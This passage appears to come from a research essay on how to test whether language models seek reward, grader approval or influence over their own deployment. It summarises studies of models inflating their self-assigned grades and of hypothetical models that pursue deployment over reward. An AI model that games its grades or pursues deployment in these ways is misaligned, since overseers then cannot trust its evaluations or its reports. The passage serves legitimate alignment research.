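Højmark and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the top row. It can distinguish a desire to do the task from a desire for the grader's approval, but not a desire for the score from a desire for reward, because the grader in their documents also gives out the reward in training. The July incident is closer to the middle row. The agents tried very hard to do well in an evaluation, which suggests they desired the score, unless they thought training would use it.

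*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examined models that could raise their own grades by doing better work or by marking themselves generously. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the immediate incentive to inflate them disappeared, which suggests that the models had not come to want high grades for their own sake. But the paper warns that a model that understood its situation better might inflate its grades anyway, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

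Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats wanting influence in deployment as a separate aim from wanting reward. A model that ultimately wanted such influence would try to get itself selected even if this meant giving up reward. In most training it would look like a model that wanted reward, so a test would have to offer it a choice between a higher reward and a better chance of deployment. Redwood Research also sets aside models that cheat by rote, which may have no aim beyond the cheating itself.

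*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by researchers from the Apollo and OpenAI project, proposes a test for instrumental reward-seeking in general. The experimenter would change the model's belief about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals, while keeping the grader's preferences the same. A model that stopped trying to please its graders once it believed they had no such power would have wanted their approval only as a means. The follow-up suggests that current models probably try to please graders without an ulterior motive, but notes that the results so far fit either view.
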